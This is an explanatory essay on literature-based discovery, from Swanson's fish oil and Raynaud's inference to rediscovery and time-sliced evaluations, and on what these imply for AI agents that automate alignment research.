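# How well can recombining existing literature automate alignment research?

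## What literature-based discovery and automated alignment research are

Literature-based discovery (LBD) tries to find new knowledge by combining published findings that nobody had put together. Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago, began it in 1986 with a proposal about fish oil and a circulation disorder, and most LBD systems built since then search the medical literature. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. AI agents now do some of this research by reading papers, proposing methods, running experiments and reporting results. Many of their proposals recombine published work, so forty years of experience with LBD is relevant to how much progress to expect from them.

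### Swanson's fish oil inference

In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. By the mid-1980s, researchers had reported that patients with the syndrome tend to have unusually viscous blood, and that their platelets (the cell fragments that start a clot) tend to clump too readily. Researchers studying diet had reported that a fatty acid in fish oil lowers blood viscosity and makes platelets clump less. Swanson, who was not a physician, compared the titles of the two sets of articles and concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, a conclusion found in neither set. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) counted 25 articles at the core of the fish oil side of the argument and 34 on the Raynaud's side.

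Researchers call this pattern of inference the ABC model. If one paper links A to B and another links B to C, there may be a link between A and C. Take Raynaud's as A and fish oil as C. Blood viscosity is then a B, or linking term, and so is platelet clumping. The proposed connection between Raynaud's and fish oil is a candidate link, meaning one that no single paper states. (Some authors letter the chain from the other end, with the disease as C. The logic is the same.)

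Literature-based discovery looks for what Swanson called undiscovered public knowledge, which is knowledge that published work implies but that nobody has noticed or assembled. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) sets two conditions for finding it. The two literatures must be complementary, so that together they support a conclusion that neither supports alone. They must also be "noninteractive", which means that neither cites the other and later papers do not cite them together. If they do interact, somebody has probably made the connection already.

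Such gaps are to be expected because scientists cope with a growing literature by splitting into fields small enough to follow, and the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of fields. A thousand specialties make 499,500 pairs, and two thousand make almost two million. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) lists other things besides the ABC pattern that can go unnoticed between fields, including a refutation that people in the affected field never saw, a series of weak tests whose results nobody has combined, and a problem that resembles one already solved elsewhere.

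Swanson and Smalheiser said that joining two literatures does not prove a link, and that the point is to draw attention to one that "may be worth investigating". Thilakaratne and colleagues overstate the inference when they describe the ABC model as a simple syllogism and report Swanson's hypothesis as the claim that fish oil can cure Raynaud's. Swanson wrote that fish oil might benefit patients. If A affects B and B affects C, A does not necessarily affect C. Fish oil could thin the blood too little to make a difference, or thick blood could be a by-product of the disorder and not a cause. Different linking terms can also point in opposite directions. There was already evidence that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease when Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect connection suggesting that it might worsen patients' cognitive problems.

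### Open and closed discovery

Open discovery starts from A alone and looks for any C. A user interested in Raynaud's syndrome would collect everything the literature connects with it, then everything connected with each of those terms, and look for results that nobody has yet discussed together with Raynaud's. Closed discovery starts from a suspected A–C link and looks for the Bs that would explain it. This can be useful even when the link is already well known. For example, doctors knew that oestrogen replacement was associated with a lower incidence of Alzheimer's disease, and Swanson and Smalheiser used indirect connections to suggest why.

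Their program, Arrowsmith, served both purposes. For a closed search, it took the titles of articles on A and on C, listed every word found in both sets, and removed about 5,000 words too general to be useful. It then displayed the matching titles for a person to read. Swanson and Smalheiser thought that recognising a meaningful connection took a high level of expertise, and they designed the software to help experts do this.

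Open discovery is harder because the possibilities multiply at each step. If a disease has 100 linking terms and each of those leads to 100 further concepts, the user faces 10,000 paths. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, four LBD practitioners writing for the OECD, call the number of potential A–C links in the literature "astronomical". They say the real problem is filtering these for the few that are new, plausible, non-trivial and interesting enough for a scientist to pursue.

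### What an automated alignment researcher does

Much alignment research looks like ordinary experimental science. Researchers choose a failure such as sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user believes a wrong one. They train the model differently and measure whether the failure becomes rarer. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith calls this empirical alignment research and distinguishes it from conceptual alignment research, in which researchers often have no experiment to run and can evaluate an argument only by thinking about it.

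An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that runs the experimental loop in place of a human researcher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built such agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* because, they write, the field has far more promising directions than people to work on them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made reading a separate stage in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Four "librarian" agents first compile a survey of published methods for one failure. Five AARs then work in parallel. In each round, an AAR reads the survey and the scores so far, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its choice as a short paper with at least five references. After a monitoring model approves the code, the AAR trains a small model for about half an hour, and a separate evaluator scores the result. The researchers also use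 a held-out test that the AAR never sees while it develops the method.

The simplest way to recombine literature is to apply a published method to a new failure. The AARs of Chen and colleagues mostly used preference optimization against power seeking. This general technique trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. An agent can also combine two alignment results. AARs did this against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with a harmful request), combining extra safety training with a published way of editing the part of a model's internal activity that governs refusal.

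A more ambitious form of recombination imports a result from another field. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible example in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Alignment findings often rest on shared assumptions, which makes it hard to say how much they prove together. Safety engineering specialists have proposed representing such dependencies as a network of probabilities, and Bowkis and colleagues think similar techniques may help. This form is closest to Swanson's case because the literatures on alignment and safety engineering have developed largely separately. Two papers on jailbreaks probably share many readers, so combining them is less likely to reveal something everyone had missed.

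Arrowsmith produced a candidate link and left the testing to medical researchers. An AAR also runs an experiment, so it does part of the checking itself.

### True, new, important and tested

A proposal can be true, new, important or tested, and none of these guarantees the others. Swanson's hypothesis was new in 1986, at least in print. Swanson and Smalheiser accept that no one can rule out that somebody had already had the idea privately, and they claim only to have found no printed evidence of it. Swanson treated a lack of co-citations as a sign that a hypothesis had not been proposed before. This is an easy way to check novelty, but it doesn't test whether the hypothesis is correct.

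The hypothesis was new, and it went untested for two years. In 1988, researchers at Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial, which Swanson cited in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). Testing showed that the hypothesis was partly true. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's but not those with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease.

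The fish oil paper was important to information science, where it founded a field, but it seems to have changed rather little for patients. In an extract from his handbook *Adjuvant Medical Care* (2023) on the Taylor & Francis website, Charles Theisler writes that fish oil "may reduce symptoms" in primary Raynaud's and credits the finding to one study.

These qualities can also conflict. Smalheiser and colleagues give the example that if dexamethasone, a steroid, helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids may help too. That proposal has a good chance of being true, but it would interest few specialists because they would have thought of it themselves. The further a hypothesis departs from current knowledge, the more surprising it is and, other things being equal, the less likely it is to be true. A system that ranks proposals by plausibility will therefore tend to put obvious ones first.

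### Measuring proposals and the work of checking them

Four terms describe how well a system, or a person reviewing its output, separates good proposals from bad. For example, a pool of 1,000 candidate links might contain 50 good ones.

- The base rate is the share of good proposals in the pool before any checking. Here it is 5%.
- Precision is the share of a system's proposals that count as correct. If the system puts forward 100 links and 20 are good, its precision is 20%.
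- Recall is the share of the correct links that the system put forward. It found 20 of 50, so its recall is 40%.
- A false positive is a proposal that someone accepts, or a system ranks highly, although it is untrue, already known or of no use. A true link that appeared in a paper last year is a false positive for anyone looking for new ones.

The share of accepted proposals that are good, called precision, depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all proposals that are good. If *b* is the base rate and a reviewer accepts a share *s* of the good proposals and a share *f* of the bad ones, precision is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones. With a base rate of 5%, the reviewer accepts 40 good proposals and 95 bad ones out of every 1,000 reviewed, a precision of about 30%. With a base rate of 50%, the same reviewer's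 precision is 89%.

How well a reviewer can do depends on the task. Crisp tasks have a clear test of success, such as whether a proof is valid, while fuzzy tasks rest on judgement, such as deciding what a paper's results imply. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise because people reliably recognise a good answer, as when they check whether a photograph contains a bus. The difficult ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from physics, where most nineteenth-century researchers accepted a light-carrying ether without evidence for it. They argue that alignment has many tasks of this sort. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and must judge what the results show.

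### How much, and at what cost in checking

The question is how much of alignment research can be done by recombining existing literature, and how much checking the results would need. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, said that he would want AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, because research output would then rise by a factor of ten, a hundred or a thousand. If the automated tasks took people no time, automating 99% would leave one hundredth of the work, and the same staff could do a hundred times as much. But if checking an automated task took a person a tenth of the time that doing it would have taken, the gain would fall to a factor of about nine.

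Researchers disagree about how much of the work is crisp enough to check easily. Leike's later essay *Alignment is not solved* describes automated alignment research as a whole as a "hard fuzzy task", but argues that several areas already have usable measures of progress and that researchers spend very little of their time on decisions of taste. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that time is the wrong measure, because even a task that looks crisp, such as probing a model for bad behaviour, involves many small judgements about what to look for and how to read the results. Those judgements affect the larger conclusion about whether a system is safe. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation could replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck.

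Swanson said the way to find successful hypotheses is to make a lot of guesses, "then get rid of those that are wrong." How much work this takes depends almost entirely on the second step. Testing the fish oil hypothesis took 32 patients and 17 weeks. When an automated alignment researcher (AAR) has a benchmark to aim at, testing an idea takes about half an hour of training and a round of scoring. Nobody has a comparable test for a conceptual argument about systems that do not exist yet.

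## Tests that ask systems to rediscover known findings

A clinical trial takes months and tests a single candidate link, so developers mostly test LBD systems on past discoveries. They give the system only the literature published before a discovery and check whether it proposes the same link. For fish oil and Raynaud's, the cutoff is late 1985. The title searches in *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) return 1,273 records on Raynaud's up to that date and 153 on fish oil. Open discovery is scored by where fish oil ranks among the system's candidates, and closed discovery is usually scored by the share of Swanson's linking terms that the system recovers.

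Gordon and Lindsay ran the first such test by outsiders in 1996 because, according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, nobody else had reported trying to confirm or refute Swanson's work. Thilakaratne and colleagues found in their review that rediscovery has since become by far the most common way to evaluate LBD systems. It is also easy to set up, because Swanson's papers supply a starting term, a cutoff date and a list of linking terms, as Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt (2008) note in *Evaluation of Literature-Based Discovery Systems*. They add that several early replications checked only the linking terms and did not assess how hard it would have been to find the target.

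### Where fish oil and magnesium rank

The other standard target is magnesium. In 1988 Swanson proposed that magnesium deficiency contributes to migraine. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, looked for both targets in a network built from 12.9 million records in MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals. The network joined two items, such as a drug and a disease, whenever a title or abstract mentioned both. Wren first ranked candidates by the number of linking terms they shared with the disease. Fish oil ranked 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th for migraine. The top-ranked items included "blood" and "females", which share linking terms with almost everything.

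To push such items down, Wren scored each link by dividing how often its two terms appear together by how often they would by chance. If two terms each appear in 10% of records, they would appear together in 1% by chance, so a pair that appears together in 5% scores 5. Each path from A through B to C gets the lower of its two link scores, on the reasoning that the weaker link limits the whole path. The rankings then looked more sensible, but fish oil fell to 1,512th and magnesium to 458th. The new method was still much better than counting at ranking known strong associations highly, though the comparison favoured it somewhat because Wren used the same measure to define a strong association.

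Wren's network held 112,805 items, and most of them turn up as candidates for any starting term, so 1,025th place is within the top 2%. That is much better than chance, but too low to help someone reading the list from the top. The records also went up to May 2003, so the test was not a strict rerun of 1985.

Ten years later, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, ranked magnesium first, whereas earlier systems had ranked it 5th or 11th at best. The team trained a classifier on 80 linking terms for Alzheimer's disease, half of them relevant, and used it to discard irrelevant linking terms for migraine. This cut the migraine terms from 2,898 to 529.

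However, magnesium tied for first place with carbon, and the next two candidates were "ions" and nitrogen. Magnesium probably did well because so many papers mention it. Before the classifier removed anything, magnesium was connected with 1,405 of the 2,898 linking terms, which already put it in second place. Fish oil was connected with only 148 of 1,852 linking terms and never rose above 45th.

The researchers also knew what they were looking for. They ranked only elements, ions, isotopes, vitamins and lipids, a restriction that makes sense if the answer is a nutrient. Someone looking for a migraine treatment in 1987 had no reason to exclude drugs and hormones. Cheng and colleagues mention an earlier system that ranked fish oil 7th, but it relied on platelet aggregation, a linking term its developers had taken from Swanson.

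Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt warn that researchers who know the target can adjust a system until it finds that target, and that the system may then do badly on other cases. Arrowsmith reproduced earlier discoveries but missed the links between arginine and somatomedin C, a growth factor. Thilakaratne and colleagues think this kind of adjustment is the reason, though a single failure could have other causes.

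### Reaching the target by the wrong route

Preiss and Stevenson (2017), in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, tried to replicate seven discoveries. Most systems link two terms if they appear in the same title or abstract. Preiss and Stevenson instead used software that extracts statements such as "X treats Y", which ought to give fewer and more meaningful links. For four of the discoveries, they first had to remove articles that already connected the two terms in the discovery, including 27 for somatomedin C and arginine. They then counted the intermediate terms that linked each pair, before and after applying several filters.

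| Discovery | No filter | Synonyms merged | General types of term also removed | Links between highly connected terms also cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine and magnesium | 81 | 76 | 58 | 47 |
| Raynaud's and fish oil | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Somatomedin C and arginine | 232 | 221 | 157 | 114 |
| Magnesium deficiency and neurological disease | 101 | 97 | 57 | 38 |
| Alzheimer's and oestrogen | 490 | 485 | 362 | 0 |
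| Alzheimer's and indomethacin | 365 | 356 | 258 | 0 |
| Schizophrenia and calcium-independent phospholipase A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After Preiss and Stevenson merged synonyms, the two terms linking Raynaud's to fish oil were "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". A test that checked only whether the system linked Raynaud's to fish oil would have counted this as a success. The system failed to find the link through blood viscosity, partly because its extraction software missed the necessary statements. The medical thesaurus the software used also lists Raynaud disease and Raynaud phenomenon as separate concepts, so some of the evidence was filed under the other name.

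When Preiss and Stevenson allowed two linking terms in a row, blood viscosity appeared in a chain from fish oil to pentoxifylline, a drug used for Raynaud's. But longer chains are far more numerous. Even with general terms removed, there were 510 chains for fish oil and more than 200,000 for Alzheimer's and oestrogen.

Nine such chains linked schizophrenia to the enzyme calcium-independent phospholipase A2, all through parathyroid hormone. Preiss and Stevenson thought all nine deserved further consideration because the hormone raises calcium levels in the blood. This is a weak reason, since the enzyme works without calcium, but a justification is easy to find when you already know where a chain should end.

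The strictest filter gave the best results when Preiss and Stevenson scored the system's predictions against later publications, but in the rediscovery test it eliminated both Alzheimer's discoveries.

### A test set of cancer discoveries

More test cases would help, but they are hard to find. To test their own system, Pyysalo, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *LION LBD*, began with 50 cancer discoveries of the form A–B–C from papers published between 2006 and 2016. They kept a discovery only if, at some earlier date, at least 100 publications had mentioned A with B, at least 100 had mentioned B with C, and few or none had mentioned A with C. Sixteen were left. Experts on the project then rejected those they considered too obvious or not new enough, which left five. One of these links the protein Nrf2 to pancreatic cancer through reactive oxygen species.

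All 50 discoveries fitted the ABC pattern in hindsight, but the first cut removed 34 of them because the literature had not met these conditions beforehand. The threshold of 100 publications was high, and Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, which rested on a few dozen articles, would probably have failed it too. Even so, a test set chosen this way contains only discoveries that LBD could have made, so it can't show what share of all discoveries LBD could make.

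Pyysalo and colleagues added five of Swanson's discoveries, leaving out fish oil because their system did not cover it. They gave the system only literature from at least five years before each discovery. It reached all ten targets in open discovery, but its lists contained as many as 137,522 candidates, out of about 195,000 items in the database. Reaching a target therefore meant little, and its rank in the list mattered much more.

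The ranking depended heavily on the scoring formula. Pyysalo and colleagues tried 48 combinations, and the median rank of the cancer targets ranged from 15 to more than 118,000. For Swanson's discoveries, one formula gave a median rank of 40,103 when it scored each path by its weaker link and 5 when it used the stronger link. The stronger-link version gave a median of 125 on the cancer cases. The team chose a default formula with medians of 29 and 6, but they chose it using the same ten cases, so these figures probably overstate how well it would do on new ones.

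Pyysalo and colleagues also examined some of the other candidates, which most rediscovery tests ignore. They judged 17 of 50 highly ranked candidates from open discovery to be potential new connections. The most common error was proposing a link that experts already knew.

Crichton, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery*, tried neural networks on the same ten cases. They checked each network against the test cases after every five rounds of training and reported its best result. Even with this advantage, the best network had a worse median rank (14.9) than counting the sentences that mention two items together (11.5). Its mean rank was better, at 522 against 1,926.

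Crichton and colleagues prefer the mean rank because a median can hide very bad results. On Swanson's five discoveries, one of the older formulas had a median rank of 5 and a mean of 3,956, so at least one target must have ranked close to 10,000th or worse. Someone using the system on a new question could not tell whether theirs was such a case.

### How much a rediscovery proves

In *Literature-based discovery*, Moreau (2023) argues that the field is "built on sand" because it has never had an adequate method of evaluation. Researchers have tested their systems on the same few discoveries for three decades, and they know the answers when they design the systems. Moreau contrasts this with medicine, where nobody would treat a study of a few patients as conclusive and double-blind trials stop doctors and patients from influencing the result.

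Moreau also points out that Swanson had both Raynaud's and migraine, and asks how much his personal motivation contributed to discoveries now credited to the method. Other people tested the fish oil hypothesis, so this doesn't count against it, but the two cases are a poor sample because they come from one man's search for help with his own illnesses. A system that reproduces them may not do as well on a question that nobody has studied so closely.

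Moreau accepts rediscovery as a "reasonably sound" method and objects mainly to the small number of cases, most of which originally came from literature-based discovery (LBD). Moreau proposes a large shared benchmark, with tests on later publications as a stopgap, but considers those tests too noisy to be a lasting solution.

Rediscovery can reasonably serve as a minimum test. If a system ranked 137,522 candidates at random, the target would have about a 1 in 6,900 chance of landing in the top 20, and trying 48 formulas would still leave that chance below 1%. A high rank is therefore very unlikely to be luck. But it may show only that the target is a common term, so simple counting is a better baseline than chance. Failures can also be useful. Preiss and Stevenson found the problem with synonyms by asking why fish oil was missing.

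But a low rank doesn't always mean a system has failed. Wren objects that the test treats Swanson's approach as the correct way to find relevant connections. The thousand or so items ranked above fish oil might include better ideas, and nobody has checked. For the same reason, rediscovery tests measure almost nothing about precision. If magnesium comes 15th, the score is the same whether the 14 candidates above it are all promising or all useless. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt call the method "powerful yet incomplete", and note that one helpful candidate among a great many unhelpful ones is unlikely to be much use.

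### Language models may already know the answer

A cutoff date works for a program that uses only the articles it is given. A language model's training data almost certainly includes Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, so withholding everything published after 1985 would not make the test fair. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) raises this problem for fixed benchmarks in general and proposes a benchmark that its developers keep updating with new findings.

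*FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can rediscover published results by writing and running code. To check for memorisation, its developers compared each model's performance on equally difficult findings published before and after its knowledge cutoff. They found no strong sign that models did consistently better on the older findings, as they should have if they were remembering papers, although the groups were small and the cutoff dates approximate. Having to run the experiment also stops an agent from just reciting the answer. But an agent that remembers a paper's conclusion may still know which experiment to try and which result to look for. An automated alignment researcher would have the same advantage if its developers asked it to rediscover a published training method.

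## Tests that ask systems to predict later publications

A time-sliced test checks a system against everything scientists published after a cutoff date, instead of a handful of famous discoveries. The system reads only the earlier literature and lists candidate links, and the evaluators count how many appear in later papers. The later papers can provide a million correct answers instead of ten, so the evaluators can measure precision and recall. Having so many targets also makes it harder to adjust a system until it finds them.

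### How the candidates arise

Preiss and Stevenson generated candidates with a short calculation. They built a square table, or matrix, M, with a row and a column for every term. The entry for two terms is positive if some paper states a link between them, and zero otherwise. Multiplying M by itself gives M², in which the entry for two terms is positive if at least one linking term connects them. A function, norm, then turns every positive entry into 1. The candidates come from subtracting one table from the other:

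norm(M²) − norm(M)

An entry of 1 means two terms share a linking term but have no direct link, which makes the pair a candidate. An entry of −1 means they have a direct link but share no linking term. An entry of 0 means they have both kinds of connection or neither.

For example, suppose papers link Raynaud's with blood viscosity, blood viscosity with fish oil, Raynaud's with "patient", and "patient" with hip fracture. The subtraction gives the following result, with the diagonal (each term paired with itself) left out.

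| | Raynaud's | Blood viscosity | Fish oil | Patient | Hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raynaud's | | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Blood viscosity | −1 | | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fish oil | 1 | −1 | | 0 | 0 |
| Patient | −1 | 1 | 0 | | −1 |
| Hip fracture | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | |

Every pair appears twice, so there are three candidates. The calculation gives all three the same score. Raynaud's and fish oil, which share blood viscosity, are the pair Swanson wanted. Raynaud's and hip fracture share only "patient", which means only that people suffer from both. Blood viscosity and "patient" share Raynaud's, a link that is true but useless because every patient's blood has some viscosity.

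General terms create most of the excess candidates because the number of candidates a term can create grows roughly with the square of its links. A term with 10 links can create up to 45 candidates, and a term with 10,000 links can create almost 50 million. Preiss and Stevenson's most effective filter therefore discards a link if both of its terms have more than a set number of links.

### A billion candidates

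Preiss and Stevenson applied the calculation to everything in MEDLINE up to the end of 2005. They scored the candidates against 1,193,495 links that first appeared in abstracts between 2006 and 2015.

| Filter | Candidates | Appeared in 2006–2015 | Precision | Recall | Candidates per term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms merged | 1,049,250,170 | 526,363 | 0.05% | 44% | 11,131 |
| General types of term also removed | 386,952,997 | 268,327 | 0.07% | 22% | 6,099 |
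| Only drugs, genes, disorders, physiology and anatomy kept | 243,218,893 | 190,072 | 0.08% | 16% | 4,952 |
| General types removed and links between highly connected terms cut | 131,199,050 | 213,193 | 0.16% | 18% | 2,232 |

When only synonyms were merged, about one candidate in 2,000 appeared in a paper within the next ten years. The best filter improved this to about one in 600, but it removed three-fifths of the correct candidates. Someone who used it to look up an average term would have to read 2,232 candidates, of which three or four would appear in later papers.

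A shared linking term does seem to help predict which candidates appear later. When Preiss and Stevenson also allowed chains with two linking terms, with synonyms merged, this added about 2.7 billion candidates, of which only 7,938 (about one in 340,000) appeared later. Candidates with a single linking term were roughly 170 times as likely to appear. Common terms probably account for part of this gap, since they also tend to appear together in new papers.

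The results depend heavily on what counts as a link. *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery* (Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas, 2015) compared six definitions of a link on literature from 2000 to 2005. Treating any two terms in the same abstract as linked produced 14.6 billion candidates. Three programs that analyse the grammar of each sentence produced between 74 million and 198 million.

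Preiss and colleagues then used the same three programs to extract new links from papers published between 2006 and 2010. The larger answer key contained the 1,964,016 links found by at least one program, and the smaller one contained the 4,106 found by all three. The shortest list of candidates had a precision of 1.2% against the larger key and 0.004% against the smaller one, an almost 300-fold difference. Its recall was 45% against the larger key and 74% against the smaller one. A precision figure from a time-sliced test therefore means little without a description of the answer key.

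### Why an unconfirmed candidate may still be good

Even with Preiss and Stevenson's best filter, 99.8% of the candidates did not appear in publications from the following decade. This figure is not an error rate, because the answer key held only 1.2 million links. At most 0.9% of a list of 131 million candidates could have matched it.

Some of the missing candidates may be true links that nobody had studied by 2015. Others are too obvious to publish, like the link between blood viscosity and patients. The rest are wrong. Preiss and Stevenson mention the first two explanations and also argue that the list is not unreasonably long, because the medical thesaurus they used gained about 30 million relations over the same period. That growth shows that many relations exist, but not that these candidates are among them.

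In *Is automatic detection of hidden knowledge an anomaly?* (2019), Preiss worked from relations entered in the thesaurus by hand, and seems to conclude that this rules out incorrect candidates. Using these relations rules out only the candidates that result from misreading a paper, because two correct links can still lead to a false conclusion.

Nobody has measured what proportions of a list this size are untested, obvious or wrong. Experts would have to read a random sample of the entries, most of which would probably be dull.

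### Why a confirmed candidate may be worthless

Moreau makes the opposite objection, that most links in the answer key are not discoveries. Many time-sliced tests count any two terms that first appear together after the cutoff date as a link. Ebola virus and professional burnout appear together in MEDLINE, and so do Alzheimer's disease and "elderly". A system that predicts either pair gets the same credit as one that predicts a new treatment. Moreau therefore thinks these tests measure how well a system predicts co-occurrences, "which are often arbitrary".

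Moreau offers the Ebola pair as an example of chance, but an epidemic could easily exhaust the nurses who work through it, and a paper on that subject might be useful. The example better supports another of Moreau's points, that researchers have never agreed on what a discovery is.

Preiss and Stevenson largely avoided this problem by counting only pairs for which a sentence states a relation. But SemRep, the program they used to extract the relations, makes mistakes. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) reports that in some evaluations, up to 27% of SemRep's errors came from trouble identifying medical terms.

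Human curation removes such errors but not the trivial links. One of the new relations in Preiss's thesaurus data linked a 2% miconazole cream to miconazole. Preiss also tried keeping only links from diseases to drugs, chemicals or genes, which an earlier system had considered more likely to be interesting. This cut the answer key for one period from 10,237 links to 275, and for another from 24,772 to 649. If those are the links that users want, about 97% of the links that these two answer keys counted as discoveries were ones users didn't want.

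### Filtering out what everyone knows

Preiss's main idea was that interesting links should look unusual among many correct but dull ones. Preiss therefore trained anomaly detectors, the kind of program banks use to spot fraud. The detectors used the types of term at each end of a candidate link, the number and types of its linking terms, and the relations that joined them. In one run, Preiss trained them on candidates generated from 2006 data, some of which had entered the thesaurus by 2010. Preiss then applied them to candidates from 2010 and scored the results against additions to the thesaurus up to 2013.

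According to the abstract, this raised the F-measure tenfold, but the results table shows a gain of about twofold. The F-measure combines precision and recall, and equals twice the number of correct candidates divided by the number of candidates plus the number of links in the answer key. In the run that ended in 2013, the better detector raised it from 0.0049 to 0.0099, and the gains in the other periods were similar. On links that software had extracted from abstracts, the F-measure started at 0.0014 and rose by at most 0.0024.

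Even the twofold gain is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. The better detector cut the list by only about 6%, from 2,104,116 candidates to 1,986,652. Removing 6% of a list cannot raise its F-measure by more than about 6%, even if every candidate removed was wrong. Preiss may have calculated the measure differently, or the table may contain an error. The other detector cut the list to 352,518, which would save a reader far more work, but its F-measure was only 0.0055.

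Preiss (2023), in *Avoiding background knowledge*, filtered the input instead of the output. Most statements in a paper repeat what its readers already know, so Preiss trained a language model to identify the ones describing the paper's own contribution. The training data came from COVID-19 papers and relied on the assumption that a paper's contribution appears in both the abstract and the main text. Using only these statements reduced the number of candidates from 11,736,755 to 12,512. Preiss scored both lists against three answer keys of later links, drawn from all of PubMed, from abstracts in the COVID-19 collection, and from only the "important" statements in that collection.

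| Statements used | Candidates | Precision, all PubMed abstracts | Precision, COVID-19 abstracts | Precision, important COVID-19 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,736,755 | 0.777% | 0.183% | 0.004% |
| Important only | 12,512 | 0.408% | 0.304% | 0.040% |

The filter lowered precision against the largest answer key and raised it against the other two. Preiss thinks the largest key gives credit for background knowledge. Preiss's example is a candidate, counted as a correct prediction, that joined "at home" to "cancer patient" through "complication" and "disease".

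The explanation is plausible, but the tenfold gain in the last column is weak evidence for it. A precision of 0.040% on 12,512 candidates means about five were correct, compared with more than 400 in the unfiltered list. The same language model also chose the statements for that answer key, which probably favoured the filtered list. The middle column is more convincing because it does not depend on the model's judgement. By that measure, the filter kept about 38 of more than 21,000 correct candidates. Losing so many may be acceptable, because a person could read 12,512 candidates but not 11.7 million.

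### Scoring links by their importance

A different approach keeps all the links in the answer key and records how much each one mattered. In *Dyport*, Tyagin and Safro (2023) first excluded much of the noise by requiring every link to appear both in an expert-curated database and in an abstract. They trained several systems on literature up to 2015, tested them on links from 2016, and used data up to 2022 to estimate each link's importance. The estimate combines six measures, including citations and how much the link helped a model predict later links.

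All the systems were worse at predicting important links than unimportant ones, and the gap was especially wide for systems that did well overall. A high average score may therefore mainly reflect success at predicting unimportant links. Performance also declined steadily from the 2016 test year to the 2022 one.

Part of this result follows from how Tyagin and Safro define importance. One of their six measures gives higher scores to links between terms with few neighbours in common, which are almost by definition harder to predict from a network. The measures are also mostly weakly correlated, with no pair above 0.17 except citations and mentions (0.48), so a link that ranks high on one measure may not rank high on the others.

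Dyport's scores can't be compared with the precision figures above. For every true link, Tyagin and Safro made up ten false ones, and they measured how often a system ranked a true link above a false one. One in eleven links in this test was therefore true, compared with about one in 2,000 in Preiss and Stevenson's unfiltered list.

### Time-sliced tests of language models

Language models write whole hypotheses instead of pairs of terms, so evaluators need another way to decide whether a later paper confirms one. Ke, George and colleagues (2025), in *BIODISCO*, measured how similar generated hypotheses were in meaning to published ones. Their system, BioDisco, is a team of language-model agents that search the medical literature and a database of known relations. They gave it the background to 134 findings published in August 2023 but let it search only papers published before 2023. The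 median similarity was 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.34 between published hypotheses on unrelated topics.

This test is easy to pass because BioDisco was given the topic. Almost any sensible sentence about the right disease would resemble the published hypothesis more than a sentence about something else would. A harder test would use plausible but wrong hypotheses on the same topic for comparison.

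In their other test, Ke and colleagues gave BioDisco 300 pairs, each made up of two genes, a gene and a chemical, or a gene and a disease. Later papers had reported a positive or negative relationship for each pair. BioDisco's hypotheses had the right direction for 90% of the chemical–gene pairs, 82% of disease–gene pairs and 83% of gene–gene pairs. Guessing would get about half right, so this is much better evidence that a language model can anticipate results. But Ke and colleagues supplied both members of every pair and left out pairs with no relationship, so BioDisco never had to do the hard part of open discovery, which is picking the right pair from millions of wrong ones.

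*Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (Viviers, de Bruin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to open discovery. The system groups nanomedicine papers by meaning, looks for areas between the groups that contain few papers, and uses a language model to suggest ideas that would connect the groups. It could read only papers published before 2020. Each of 195 tasks had a target paper from the next six years, and an idea succeeded if a search based on it returned that paper among the first ten results. Ideas that closely matched a paper from before 2020 did not count.

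By this standard, 10.8% of the ideas succeeded. Another 27.7% were too close to older work, and 61.0% missed the target but matched some other later paper. The success rate by topic ranged from 27.1% for biosensors to zero for vaccines, with antimicrobial coatings at 2.0%.

The 10.8% figure relies on hindsight. For each task, Viviers and colleagues kept whichever idea came closest to the target paper, a choice nobody could have made in 2019. They call the figure an upper bound. The success rate among the ideas they did not keep was 3.6%.

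Viviers and colleagues interpret the 61.0% as evidence that the system often reached the right area of future research. But an idea could count toward this figure with a match that their own scale classes as "background only", and only one of the 195 ideas matched nothing. They designed comparisons with simpler methods, including a random control, but report results only for the full system, so we can't tell whether 61.0% is impressive.

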